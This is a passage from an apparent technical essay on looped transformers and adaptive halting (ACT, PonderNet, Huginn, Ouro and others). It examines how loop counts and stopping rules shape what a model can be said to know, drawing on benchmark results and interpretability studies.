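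The artificial tasks show that extra steps help, but they are weaker evidence that the network needs to choose how many to take. *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) found that repeating each input a fixed number of times worked as well as ACT or better on the tasks it considered. Someone still had to pick the number of repeats for each task, much as Graves had to pick τ.

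### Stopping at each position

*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) applied ACT to a looped transformer, giving each position in the text its own halting values. When a position stops, the model copies its state forward unchanged, and the positions still running can attend to it.

On questions about simple stories, the model with halting averaged 2.3 steps per position when the answer needed one fact from the story, 3.1 when it needed two and 3.8 when it needed three. When predicting the last word of a passage, it averaged 8.2 steps and outperformed models fixed at six, eight or nine, so the gain didn't come just from running longer. Halting slightly worsened translation. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) recounts that later versions often dropped halting.

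Per-position halting complicates the halting-rule definition because a question no longer has one stopping time. If the model stops after two steps at "Frankenstein" and after six at the question mark, its answer depends on both counts, so the budget has to list a step count for each position.

### PonderNet: an answer from one step

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, changed what the halting value means. In PonderNet, λₙ is the probability of stopping at step n given that the network hasn't stopped already. The overall probability of stopping at step n is then:

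> pₙ = λₙ × (1 − λ₁) × … × (1 − λₙ₋₁)

With the same three values, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, and a forced stop at the third step, the probabilities of stopping at each step are 0.1, 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and the remaining 0.63. In use, the network decides at random at each step whether to stop, and returns the output of the step where it stops. With the earlier outputs, it answers 0.2, 0.4 or 0.9, and never 0.68.

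Training scores each step separately and averages the losses:

> loss = Σ pₙ × L(y, ŷₙ) + β × KL(p ‖ geometric prior)

L is the loss for giving the answer ŷₙ when the right answer is y. If the right answer is "yes" and the loss is the negative logarithm of the output, the weighted average of the three losses is 0.47. Averaging the outputs first, with the same weights, and then taking the loss would give 0.36. PonderNet averages the losses, so a good output at the third step doesn't reduce the loss from a poor output at the first.

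The second term replaces the ponder cost. The KL divergence measures how far the stopping probabilities are from a geometric distribution, in which the chance of stopping is the same at every step. Setting that chance to 0.2 pushes the network towards about five steps on average. The term discourages longer runs, but it also pushes the network to give every step some probability of stopping. The weight β sets the strength of the term.

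Banino and colleagues trained PonderNet and ACT on parity problems with 1 to 48 non-zero entries, then tested them on longer problems with 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost perfect and ACT was at chance. PonderNet used about five steps on the longer problems, almost twice as many as on problems of the size it was trained on. This supports letting the halting rule set the number of steps, since a cap chosen from the training problems would have cut the longer calculations short.

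PonderNet makes clear which output counts as the answer, but the number of steps it runs is now random. In the worked example, the network stops before the third step 37% of the time, and when it does, it answers wrongly if the right answer is "yes". Whether it knows the answer therefore depends on the error rate ε that the researcher allows in the definition of knowing.

### The price of another step

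Under the halting-rule definition, what a network knows depends on how heavily its developers penalized each step during training. In Graves's logic task, a high enough time penalty τ cut the number of steps to one, and the network then behaved like one without ACT. It had the same design and training data as the networks that made almost no errors, and only τ differed.

Graves says that τ must be "hand-chosen" and that behaviour is quite sensitive to it. He suggests that it could be chosen in a more principled way if the costs of computation and error could be compared, for instance in money. This would be sensible engineering, but the next network trained could then know less because electricity had become more expensive.

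PonderNet is less sensitive. It failed on parity only when the prior was set to about one step, and with a prior of ten steps it used roughly three. The problem returns in larger models. Wu and colleagues found that scoring every iteration, as PonderNet does, worked in their language models only with a strong prior. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a gate (a halting unit) that learned early in training to exit after the first loop when the prior was too weak. The later loops then received no training signal, and the model behaved like a plain transformer. This failure wasn't visible in the ordinary language-modelling loss.

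In the logic example, however, a network trained with a heavy penalty for extra steps may never have learned the longer calculation, in which case it really does know less. To distinguish this from stopping too soon, a researcher has to override the halting rule and look at the later steps.

### Whether learned gates stop at the right time

Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, did this with small models trained on arithmetic. Each problem was an expression with up to ten operations, evaluated modulo 23, and the models could run up to six loops. Some models had a learned gate trained in PonderNet's way. The others had no gate, and training gave each loop the same fixed weight for every problem. After training, the researchers added a simple rule that stopped these gateless models when the best answer's score was far enough ahead of the second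 best.

With a prior that favored early loops, the models without a gate needed an average of 1.38 loops to reach 95% accuracy and 1.55 to reach 99%. Under the same prior, models with the simplest learned gate needed 2.80 loops to reach 95%, and none reached 98%. Those with a more complex gate needed 3.58 loops to reach 95%.

One gated model was right about 75% of the time after an average of 1.59 loops. Running it for all six loops raised this only to 76.1%, so stopping early lost few right answers. The stopping probabilities also set how much each loop's errors count in training, so a learned gate affects what the loops compute. To check this, the researchers froze the trained models and fitted new gates to them. The new gates worked well on a model trained with fixed weights on each loop's errors, but brought no improvement on one trained jointly with a gate.

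The learned gates did allow more loops for harder expressions. They tracked difficulty, but this didn't make the state at the chosen loop correct.

Ouro, a looped language model with its own exit gate, shows the same separation. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, ran it for six loops and found that the gate signalled a stop 3.2 to 4.1 loops after the model's preferred next token had stopped changing. This comparison tests stability rather than correctness, since a model can settle on a wrong token immediately.

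The stopping time also depends on choices made after training. Pagadala (2026), in *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, stored the results of all four loops of Ouro's 1.4-billion-parameter version and calculated where different thresholds would have stopped it. One rule for choosing the threshold allowed an accuracy loss of up to one percentage point on development questions. A stricter rule also required a statistical upper bound on that loss to stay within one point. On a set of science questions, the same gate would have stopped after about 2.4 loops on average under the first rule, with an accuracy loss of 1.57 points on new questions. Under the stricter rule, it would have stopped after about 3.5 loops, with a loss of 0.20 points.

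Even with a fixed threshold, it matters which iteration count a researcher reports as the budget. In the 370-million-parameter model that Wu and colleagues trained on mixtures, the stopping probabilities implied an average of 3.7 iterations. But the usual rule stops a token only once its cumulative stopping probability reaches 90%, and under it tokens ran for 7.8 of the eight iterations on average. A token with 18% of its probability on the eighth iteration has reached only 82% by the seventh, so it runs for all eight, however low its average. Processing many sequences together adds a third count, because the batch runs until its slowest token stops. For a definition of knowledge, the relevant count is the iteration at which the rule stops the token and the model's answer is read.

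### Adding a halting rule to a frozen model

A cleaner test of the halting-rule definition keeps the model's weights fixed and changes only the rule. *RecurTrace* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. It freezes a Qwen3 language model with 1.7 billion parameters and repeats three of its middle layers, adding small modules that give each repeated layer access to its own states from earlier loops. *HALO* (2026) also adds learned halting to a frozen model, through a small refinement head.

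RecurTrace trains its halting unit to predict whether more loops would help. For each training example, the researchers compute the loss after different numbers of loops. The target is "continue" if some later loop lowers the loss by more than a set margin, and "stop" otherwise. There is no penalty for computation. The researchers compared this rule with others on the same looped model, using 2,400 maths word problems and averaging over three training runs.

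| Stopping rule | Average loops | Correct answers out of 2,400 |
|---|---|---|
| ACT or PonderNet | 1.00 | 1,199 |
| Always two loops | 2.00 | 1,313 |
| RecurTrace, with a minimum of two loops | 2.04 | 1,366 |
| Always eight loops | 8.00 | 1,287 |
| Always sixteen loops | 16.00 | 1,141 |

Replacing the ACT rule with RecurTrace's adds 167 correct answers, so under the halting-rule definition the model now knows more. Wang and colleagues tried three penalty strengths each for ACT and PonderNet, and the model stopped after one loop in all six settings. They attribute this to adding a penalty to a frozen model, and don't take it as refuting either method as originally designed.

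Most of the improvement came from the two-loop minimum, which a person had set. Without it, RecurTrace's halting unit also stopped mostly after one loop. With it, the unit stopped at the minimum on 97.3% of questions and continued on only about 65. Continuing changed 56 of those answers from wrong to right and three from right to wrong, so the unit's few decisions to continue were accurate.

The researchers also calculated that accuracy would rise from 56.9% with the learned rule to 61.0% if someone picked, for each question, a number of loops at which the model was right. The halting-rule definition rightly doesn't count this difference as knowledge, because whoever picks the loops must already know the answer.

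## Huginn: a language model whose loop count the user sets

The person running Huginn sets the number of loops, and the model has no trained component that decides when to stop. The same weights work at 4, 32 or 1,000 loops. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues introduced the model in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* as a proof of concept, with 3.5 billion parameters and 800 billion tokens of training text. The released code runs 32 loops by default, according to *The Ignition Index* (2026).

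### Two layers in, four in the loop, two out

The model has eight layers. The first two, called the prelude, run once and turn the prompt into a set of vectors, e. The next four form the core, which repeats r times. The last two, the coda, run once and produce the next-token probabilities:

> e = P(prompt)
> s₀ = random noise
> sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) for i = 1 to r
> next-token probabilities = C(sᵣ)

P, R and C are the prelude, core and coda, and s is the state that the core updates. Each loop concatenates s with e, the prelude's output, and a learned matrix reduces the result to the usual width before the core's four layers run. Because the core receives the prompt again on every loop, it doesn't have to preserve the prompt in s. At 32 loops, a token passes through 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers.

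The random start and the repeated input are meant to make the end state independent of the starting state, a property called path independence. Without it, two runs on the same question with the same number of loops could give different answers, so the loop count alone wouldn't determine what the model can answer. Geiping and colleagues report that Huginn's states follow similar paths from different random starts.

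During training, the developers drew a random loop count for each small batch of text, with a mean of about 32. Most counts were below the mean, and a few were far above it. The training loss was the ordinary one for next-token prediction, computed on the output after the drawn number of loops. To save memory, the developers sent the error signal back through only the last eight loops, a method called truncated backpropagation. Every batch still trained the prelude, because the prelude's output e enters at each of those eight loops.

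Two earlier training runs failed. In the first, the hidden states at all positions in the text became nearly identical. In the second, the core learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, and the model predicted text equally well with 1 loop and with 32. The developers fixed this by changing the normalization, which rescales the vectors inside each layer, and lowering the learning rate.

### Accuracy from 1 loop to 32

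The number of loops Huginn needs depends heavily on the test. These are percentages of correct answers on four multiple-choice benchmarks, where guessing would score 25%:

| Benchmark | 1 loop | 4 loops | 8 loops | 16 loops | 32 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (recall of science facts) | 47.1 | 80.0 | 92.1 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 29.3 | 43.5 | 58.5 | 64.7 | 65.2 |
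| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 24.1 | 28.0 | 35.2 | 37.7 | 38.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 23.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 31.3 | 31.4 |

After eight loops, Huginn's accuracy on SciQ has nearly reached its final level, while its accuracy on MMLU is still at chance. The prompt also affects how many loops help. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy stops rising after 8 to 12 loops if the prompt contains only the question, after about 20 if it also contains one worked example, and after about 32 with 25 to 50 examples.

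More loops also greatly improve Huginn's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. With written reasoning, Huginn solves none of the problems at one loop and between 34.8% and 42.1% at 32, depending on how strictly the grader treats the answer's format. After 180 billion tokens of training, it scored about 9% to 10% at 32 loops and almost nothing at one. The remaining 620 billion tokens roughly quadrupled the 32-loop score, but the one-loop score ended at zero. A researcher who tested only one loop would conclude that the model had learned no maths from this training.

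Those GSM8K scores depend on both the loop count and the amount of written reasoning, though, because the model runs its loops again for every token it writes. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) told Huginn to give only the final answer. It solved 3.1% of the problems at 4 loops and 4.9% at 32, with no further gain up to 256. In the same study, it solved far more with written reasoning, between 24.9% and 38.1%.

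In theory, a looped transformer can reproduce m steps of written reasoning in m loops. But the survey *Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that the construction proving this also adds m token positions, a wider hidden state and more attention heads. Huginn's extra loops add none of these, which may be partly why it does so badly without writing out its reasoning.

### Wrong at 4 loops, right at 32

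*Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models* (2026) reports that Huginn scored 0% at 4 loops, 31.1% at 8, 44.8% at 32 and 45.1% at 256 on a synthetic task labelled "circuit". It draws no conclusions from these scores because Huginn didn't reach the paper's threshold for competence on any task. Still, the same weights got many questions wrong at 4 loops and right at 32.

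Geiping and colleagues say that extra loops add computation "but not information", because everything the model has learned is in its parameters and available from the first loop. In Levesque's terms, the implicit beliefs are the same at 4 loops as at 32, and only the explicit ones change. When the developers tracked 400 questions loop by loop, the model answered some incorrectly at every loop count, which they attribute to facts that the model doesn't contain. A wrong answer at 4 loops might mean that the model lacks the fact or that it hasn't finished the computation, and running more loops can often show which. This test isn't conclusive, because a model might have every fact it needs and never learn to combine them.

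Huginn was trained over a range of loop counts with no sharp limits, so no single count is clearly the right one for judging what it knows. The best candidate is 32, the default and roughly the training average, but training rewarded good predictions at whatever count was drawn, so 25 or 40 would be nearly as good. A count of 4 is a much weaker choice. Under the published sampling formula, counts of 4 or fewer come up only about once in a thousand draws, so some of Huginn's failures at 4 loops probably occur because it was rarely trained to stop there.

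A researcher could also choose a loop count from the range where accuracy has levelled off. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy stays between 37.0% and 37.9% at every count tested from 32 to 1,024, so the choice among these counts hardly affects the average score.

But on a second task in *Agreement rather than normalisation*, Huginn scored 17.1% at 8 loops, 1.8% at 16 and 5.5% at 256, so its score levelled off well below its peak.

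### Stopping early, and states that don't settle

Huginn can also stop without a preset loop count, although it was not trained to do so. After each loop, the software decodes the next-token probabilities and compares them with those from the previous loop. Once the KL divergence between the two falls below 0.0005, the software stops looping and outputs the token. On MMLU questions in a chat format, Huginn stopped earliest on topics such as high-school maths and took about 3.5 more loops on moral scenarios.

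The stopping rule has a large effect on accuracy. A weight-averaged version of Huginn solved 46.6% of GSM8K problems with no early exit and between 44.4% and 44.8% with the KL rule. Stopping once the most likely token had stayed the same for five loops lowered the score to 26.5% in the basic setup, and requiring ten loops raised it to 41.9%. The most likely token can evidently stay the same for several loops before the computation is finished.

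Geiping and colleagues also traced how each token's state changes from loop to loop. Many states settle at a fixed point. Others move in circles, as the state for "3" does in a word problem about a three-egg omelette. A few drift steadily in one direction, and the developers suggest that the model could use this drift to count its loops.

Olszowiec and colleagues ran Huginn for 16 loops and used a looser standard, counting a token as settled if its last steps were less than a quarter the size of its first ones. By that standard, 98% to 100% of tokens settled. Even so, the most likely next token changed 1.4 to 1.7 times per token during those loops, far more than in the other looped models they tested. It would make more sense for the settled-state definition of knowledge to require that the decoded answer has stopped changing, because a state can circle forever while the answer stays the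 same.

### Reading the intermediate loops

The developers acknowledge that hidden reasoning is harder to oversee than written reasoning. They argue that it resembles the computation in the middle layers of any transformer, so the tools for reading those layers should also work on it.

In a five-week project on arithmetic and logic questions, von Busch (2026) decoded Huginn's states and found answers shifting from incorrect to correct over successive loops. He describes the findings as preliminary and says that the reasoning steps are only sometimes interpretable. The shift could occur because the model works through the problem in steps, or because it improves a guess at the final answer a little on each loop.

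Lu and colleagues tried to distinguish these. In a question such as 2 × 3 + 1, a model that works in steps should reach 6 before 7. They took 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly in 16 loops, with single-digit results, and ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the state predicted it after each loop. The intermediate and final results both rose quickly in rank in the early loops, with the final result generally ahead. In most examples the two swapped places around the sixth loop, which might mean the model was revising its answer in light of the intermediate result. However, the researchers found no clear sequence of steps.

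This is fairly weak evidence against step-by-step reasoning. The questions are very easy, and Huginn got only 19% of the full set right. The method would also miss an intermediate result stored in a form other than the token "6". Lu and colleagues say they can't rule out subtler reasoning.

Their other finding, that what a state decodes to depends on the decoding method, is a bigger problem for defining knowledge by a readout. They decoded each state with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output matrix directly, and with the coda lens, which runs the state through the two coda layers first. After the core's fourth layer, the logit lens produced words such as "unity" and "friendships", and the coda lens produced digits. After the first layer, the logit lens gave mostly digits, and the coda lens gave words such as "answer". A researcher who used only the wrong lens for a given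 layer would conclude that the model was not representing a number.

The coda lens at the end of a loop is the most defensible choice, because it gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped there. Olszowiec and colleagues used each model's own output path in this way. In most of the models they tested, the first loop fixed at least three quarters of the answer tokens. Huginn had fixed 33% after one loop and reached 90% between loops 8 and 11. Harder maths problems barely changed the pattern, but on plain arithmetic Huginn changed its top-ranked token more often as the numbers got longer.

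Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, looked for concepts that never appear in the prompt, such as Italy in a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. Their lens estimates how a small change in one state would alter a later one. In Huginn it works only about two loops ahead, so they fitted a separate lens for each stretch of loops. They found that Huginn keeps these concepts available across all 16 loops by recomputing them from the prompt each time rather than storing them. Knowledge that seems to last in the state therefore depends on the model receiving the prompt again.

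### More loops, worse answers

Many looped models lose accuracy when they run for too long, which researchers call overthinking. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) shows this most clearly. It trained small models with feedback only on the result of the final training loop. The models were right 100% of the time at that loop, but they had not learned to keep the answer, and at loop 64 they were right 22.3% of the time.

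Larger models show a milder version of this problem. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* that Ouro, which was trained to predict text with four loops, lost 20.47% from its peak on GSM8K after eight. To see why, they trained one-layer looped transformers to add four-digit numbers. In some designs, the hidden state grew with each loop until it left the region the model could use. In designs that rescaled the state after each update, it stayed bounded but settled on unhelpful values. Training with random loop counts, as Huginn's developers did, helped the first group considerably.

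Their remedy is a penalty on the spectral radius of the loop's Jacobian, which measures how much a small disturbance to the state grows in one loop. When the radius is below 1, small disturbances near a resting point die out. With the penalty, the fall after eight loops shrank to 8.26%, and the peak was higher. Changing the architecture can also help. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) reports that the loss of its 191-million-parameter model had risen by 0.060 at eight loops, compared with 0.454 for a plain looped model.

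Huginn's performance stays flat up to 1,024 loops, so adding loops doesn't inevitably degrade performance. Olszowiec and colleagues point to Huginn's repeated input as the reason, since Ouro receives the prompt only once. But Huginn was also trained with random loop counts and Ouro with a fixed number, so the comparison can't show which difference matters.

In Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), *LoopCoder-v2*, separately trained models with 7 billion parameters fixed 43.0% of the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified with one loop, 64.4% with two and 27.6% with three. People often cite coding models as further evidence that more loops can hurt, but because each loop count here had its own model, no single set of weights lost an ability it had. The design also runs its loops in parallel to save time, which requires giving each token the previous token's state in place of its own. The researchers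 found that the harm from this mismatch stays about the same at every loop while the benefit shrinks. The result is a good reason to build this design with one extra loop, but it is weak evidence about looping in general.

Because of overthinking, there are two ways to define what a model knows with a budget of b loops. One is to count whatever it gets right after exactly b loops, in which case its knowledge can shrink as b grows. The other is to count whatever it gets right at some loop count up to b. Its knowledge can then only grow, but someone has to pick the right loop for each question, as with back-patching. The first definition is better, even though it means that a model can lose knowledge by thinking for longer, much as people occasionally talk themselves out of a right answer.

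### Looping models that nobody trained to loop

An ordinary transformer might seem to have an obvious budget, because it learned to make one trip through its layers. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, looped such models anyway, without changing any weights. Simply repeating a block of middle layers usually lowered accuracy. They explain this by treating the block as a step of a certain length. The layers after it learned to work with states that have moved one step, and repeating the block K times moves the state about K steps. Their method takes K smaller steps instead:

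> x ← (1 − 1/K) · x + (1/K) · g(x), repeated K times

Here x is the hidden state and g is one run of the block. With K = 2, each run moves the state half as far as it normally would, so two runs leave the state roughly where a single full run would have, but in smaller steps. The largest gain was 2.64 percentage points, for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) also reports modest but consistent gains from looping frozen models.

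Berghaus, Zela and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Reasoning in Typed Decision Models via Adaptive Looping*, got a different result with the same update. They tested models that choose among fixed answers, using stories that require chaining statements about where objects are. The training stories had up to five statements and the test stories six to ten. Their main model, Von, scored 70.6% with a single pass and 70.7% when they looped it four times without retraining. After training with the loop in place, it scored 85.7%. Training the single-pass model for six times as long raised its score only to 74.9%, so extra training can't explain most of the gain.

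The two findings conflict less than they appear to. Berghaus and colleagues looped nine of 28 layers, while Chen and colleagues usually looped four. In a 28-layer Qwen3 model, Chen and colleagues found that looping four layers raised average accuracy by 0.55 points, looping six lowered it by 0.82 and looping all 28 lowered it by 27.73. Their best results were also on tests that rely heavily on stored facts, not on long chains of inference. It seems likely that looping a frozen model makes its existing computation slightly more precise, while training with the loop teaches the model a longer computation.

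If so, an ordinary model does have a natural budget of one pass, although looping can still change its score by a few points. That change complicates the definition, because the looped Qwen3 model uses only its own weights to answer some questions that it gets wrong in one pass, and nobody picks the loop count separately for each question. Under the general form of the definition, it knows those answers at the larger budget. But that budget has to specify which layers repeat, how many times they run, and how large each step is.

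Developers can also train one model for several budgets from the start. Ciccone, Taati and Jeddi (2026), in *LoopFormer*, tell the network at each loop how far through the run it is and how large a step to take. The user picks any number of loops up to a maximum, which was eight in their main model. Training combines three losses:

> loss = loss of the full run + 0.1 × loss of a shorter run + 0.1 × distance between their final states

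The shorter run has a random length, and the third term pulls its final state toward that of the full run, but never the reverse. The full run is therefore the standard for all the others, which gives LoopFormer a natural loop budget that Huginn lacks. If a two-loop run and an eight-loop run disagree, the eight-loop answer is the better one by the standard used in training.

In all of these models, the natural budget comes from how the developers trained them. Someone with the weights but no record of the training would have to run the model at many loop counts and look for where accuracy stops rising. For Huginn, that would be at about 8 loops on SciQ and 16 on MMLU.

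## Ouro and Inkling 2 Mini: what extra loops add and what they do not

Huginn's scores rose with extra loops on science questions and maths problems. The extra loops could have helped the model recall more facts or draw more conclusions from the same facts. If loops help only with drawing conclusions, a definition of knowledge could set a loop budget for conclusions and none for stored facts.

### Depth without extra parameters

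*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of model. The smallest runs a block of k layers once. The looped model runs the same block L times. The largest has kL different layers, so it does as much computation as the looped model but has L times as many layer parameters. The looped model should match the largest on tasks that need only depth, and do no better than the smallest on tasks that need only parameters.

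Several artificial tasks needed almost nothing but depth. When the models had to add 32 three-digit numbers, a single layer was never right when run once, but was right 99.6% of the time when run twelve times. Twelve different layers were right every time. On short maths problems written in symbols, a single layer scored 24.5% with one loop, 52.3% with two, 69.9% with four and 73.2% with eight. Eight different layers also scored 73.2%.

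These tasks require few facts, so the researchers also trained language models on 250 billion tokens of ordinary text. The largest had 24 layers and about a billion parameters. These are percentages of correct answers:

| Test | 4 layers, run once | 4 layers, looped six times | 24 different layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered from memory | 1.8 | 6.7 | 11.2 |
| Questions about a supplied passage | 13.8 | 26.2 | 33.9 |
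| Maths word problems | 9.7 | 24.8 | 29.3 |
| Simple reasoning, such as tracing c = a, d = c | 19.4 | 56.9 | 47.5 |

Looping closed 52% of the gap between the small and large models on questions answered from memory and 77% on maths word problems. On simple reasoning, the looped model beat the large model despite having a sixth as many layers.

The looped model's score on memory questions was more than three times the small model's, so loops seem to help at least somewhat with memory. Part of this gain is probably general improvement. When Saunshi and colleagues compared looped and ordinary models that predicted text equally well, the two kinds scored about the same on memory questions, while the looped models did better on the other tests.

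As a compromise, they also trained a 24-layer model with a penalty that made each group of four layers resemble the next. The groups ended up almost identical, yet the model scored 12.5% on memory questions and 36.4% on maths, compared with 11.2% and 29.3% without the penalty. Small differences between the groups are apparently enough for the model to store as many facts as before.

### One loop for each written step

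Saunshi and colleagues also proved that m loops can reproduce m steps of written reasoning. Their proof relies on m blank positions at the end of the prompt, which Huginn lacks.

The blank positions replace the written words. On each loop, attention brings the latest result one position to the right, and the feed-forward network turns it into the vector of the token the original model would have written. A counter freezes the positions already filled, so each loop completes one more position. After m loops, the blank positions hold the whole chain of thought as hidden vectors.

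The proof fixes the length of the prompt and the number of reasoning steps in advance and assumes the original model always picks its most likely token. The looped model needs a few extra layers, and the added width of its hidden state grows with the logarithm of the total length. It also has different weights from the original. The theorem shows that suitable weights exist, but it does not show that training would find them.

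This simulation saves no serial computation, because each loop takes slightly more steps than writing one token would. Other problems can need far fewer loops than tokens. In another theorem, Saunshi and colleagues show that one layer can compose n permutations in about log₂ n loops. The model can combine neighbouring permutations in pairs, then combine the results in pairs until one remains, so 1,024 permutations take ten loops. A chain of thought that wrote down the running result after each permutation would take about a thousand steps. The number of written tokens that a loop can replace therefore depends on the problem.

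### Ouro's four loops

Ouro, introduced in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), applies the same idea. It was trained on 7.7 trillion tokens, nearly ten times as many as Huginn. The 1.4-billion-parameter version has 24 layers and the 2.6-billion-parameter version has 48. Each runs its whole stack four times, so a token passes through 96 layers in the smaller model and 192 in the larger. The developers began with eight loops but cut the number to four after the training loss became unstable.

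After each loop, the output layer predicts the next token and an exit gate gives a probability of stopping. As in PonderNet, training weights each loop's loss by the probability of stopping there:

> loss = Σ pₜ × ℓₜ − β × H(p)

Here pₜ is the probability of stopping after loop t, and ℓₜ is the loss of the prediction at that loop. H(p) is the entropy, which is largest when the four probabilities are equal, and β sets how strongly training rewards high entropy. Zhu and colleagues explain that without the entropy term, the gate would always run to the last loop. Later loops predict better, so the gate gives them more weight, and they then get more training and improve further. *Closing the Loop* described the opposite failure, in which the gate always stopped after the first loop. Rewarding entropy amounts to using a prior that makes every stopping point equally likely, whereas PonderNet's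 prior gives more probability to early ones.

The developers then froze the language model and trained only the gate, teaching it to continue when another loop had noticeably reduced the loss on that token. At an average of 2.5 loops, this raised the score on MMLU, the exam questions also used to test Huginn, from about 64% to 66%.

Ouro's developers trained it to answer after one, two, three or four loops by including every loop in the loss. Its answer after two loops is therefore a fairer measure of what it knows at that point than Huginn's answer after four is of what Huginn knows, because Huginn's training almost never used four loops.

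| Test | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 1.4B | 41.2 | 60.4 | 66.7 | 67.5 | 64.5 |
| MMLU, 2.6B | 51.6 | 67.6 | 73.6 | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| OlympiadBench, 1.4B reasoning version | 2.2 | 59.7 | 70.7 | 71.6 | 66.8 |
| OlympiadBench, 2.6B reasoning version | 19.0 | 68.6 | 75.6 | 76.4 | 39.3 |

The reasoning versions of Ouro write out their working on OlympiadBench's competition problems. An error in one token can make the rest of the solution wrong, which may be why these scores change so sharply with the number of loops.

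MMLU includes many factual questions, and the smaller model gained 26 points on it between one loop and four. Zhu and colleagues report that the gains were large in subjects that rely on reasoning and limited in those that rely on knowledge. A comparison with Qwen3, a family of ordinary transformers, fits this pattern. The 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro scored 82.4% on a set of competition maths problems, compared with 59.6% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but scored six points lower than that model on MMLU. However, the two models had different training data, and the later stages of Ouro's training included a lot of maths.

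Ouro's answers to harmful requests also became safer with more loops. This continued from five to eight loops, while most of its benchmark scores fell, so no single loop count is best for everything the model has learned.

### Counting facts in bits

To separate storing facts from using them, Zhu and colleagues trained small models on invented biographies. They chose each person's name, gender, birth date, university, major and employer at random, so the models could get these details right only by memorizing them.

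The information in a random fact can be measured in bits. If there are 256 equally likely universities, remembering which one a person attended takes log₂ 256 = 8 bits. The researchers trained models with 1 million to 40 million parameters on facts about 20,000 to 500,000 people, then estimated how many bits each model had stored from the probability it gave to the correct details. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter whether they ran once or looped four times.

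For the use of facts, they tested arithmetic modulo 23, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing by 23. The facts here are the addition and multiplication tables, and the difficulty is in applying them in the right order. The models had to give the answer at once, with no written steps. On the longest expressions, which had 24 operations, the results were:

| Layers | Loops | Total depth | Correct answers (%) |
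|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 78.0 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 92.2 |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 35.1 |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 34.8 |

Four of these models have the same depth, so depth alone can't explain why two of them did so much better. Zhu and colleagues conjecture that a repeated procedure is easier to learn when the model has to learn only one copy of it. An ordinary transformer has to learn it separately in different layers.

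They found something similar with questions that chain three invented facts about who teaches whom. They trained six-layer models with one, two or four loops on 2.5% to 25% of all possible questions. Models with more loops needed fewer examples to learn to answer the rest.

The 2-bit result is good evidence that loops don't add storage, but weaker evidence about when a model can produce what it has stored. The looped and ordinary models were trained separately, and the looped model's capacity measure doesn't depend on whether its answers were already available after the first loop. The model could store a fact in its parameters but be unable to produce it until the fourth loop.

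### Answers that change between loops

Zhu and colleagues also examined how Ouro's answers change from one loop to the next. They gave the smaller model 1,000 pairs of questions from Quora and asked whether the two questions in each pair meant the same thing. Many pairs are ambiguous. The answer after two loops matched the answer after three on 551 pairs and the answer after four on only 361. Beyond four loops, consecutive answers almost always agreed.

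They then trained probes on the hidden states to predict the answer at the end of a loop. Probes on states within that loop did well, but probes on the state at the end of the previous loop did not. For a Qwen3 model that writes out its reasoning, a probe predicted the eventual answer almost perfectly, which they take as a sign that the written reasoning made little difference. They conclude that Ouro's loops contribute to the decision, while written reasoning may only justify a decision already made.

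Agreement on only 361 pairs is odd, though, because two sets of evenly split random yes-or-no guesses would agree on about 500. Ouro's answers after four loops mostly reversed its answers after two. Its default answer may have changed. If it said "yes" to 80% of pairs after two loops and to 20% after four, the answers would agree on about 320 pairs even if they didn't depend on the questions. The loops clearly change the answers, but we can't tell from agreement counts whether they do so by working anything out.

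Another of their experiments gives a better reason to treat the fourth loop's answer as the model's own. Each loop stores its own keys and values for use in processing later tokens, which takes four times the usual memory. When the developers kept only the fourth loop's keys and values during generation, Ouro scored 78.85% on the GSM8K school maths problems, almost the same as with all four loops' keys and values, but its score fell to 18.73% when they kept only the first loop's. Ouro evidently relies on what the last loop produced for earlier tokens, so what it can act on depends on running all four loops.

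### Combining facts that training kept apart

A model may do well on chained questions because its training included many similar chains. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tested whether looped models can combine facts that were never combined in training. They invented 2,000 entities and 40,000 facts linking them. The models saw every fact on its own, but 5% of the facts never appeared in a two-step training question. The test used two-step questions built only from that 5%.

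An ordinary four-layer transformer failed completely. The same four layers succeeded when trained with two loops, and they learned faster with four loops. An ordinary eight-layer transformer also failed, although it had the same depth as the two-loop model and twice as many parameters.

The researchers decoded the hidden states to see what went wrong. Take the example from Biran and colleagues, a question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". The eight-layer model could find the equivalent of John Lennon but not of Yoko Ono. To get from Lennon to his spouse, its later layers need to hold the fact about who she is. Training had required that fact only on its own, so nothing in training led the model to store a copy there. The model also found the intermediate answer late, around the seventh of its eight layers. A looped model avoids the problem because its second loop reuses the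 same layers, and so the same facts.

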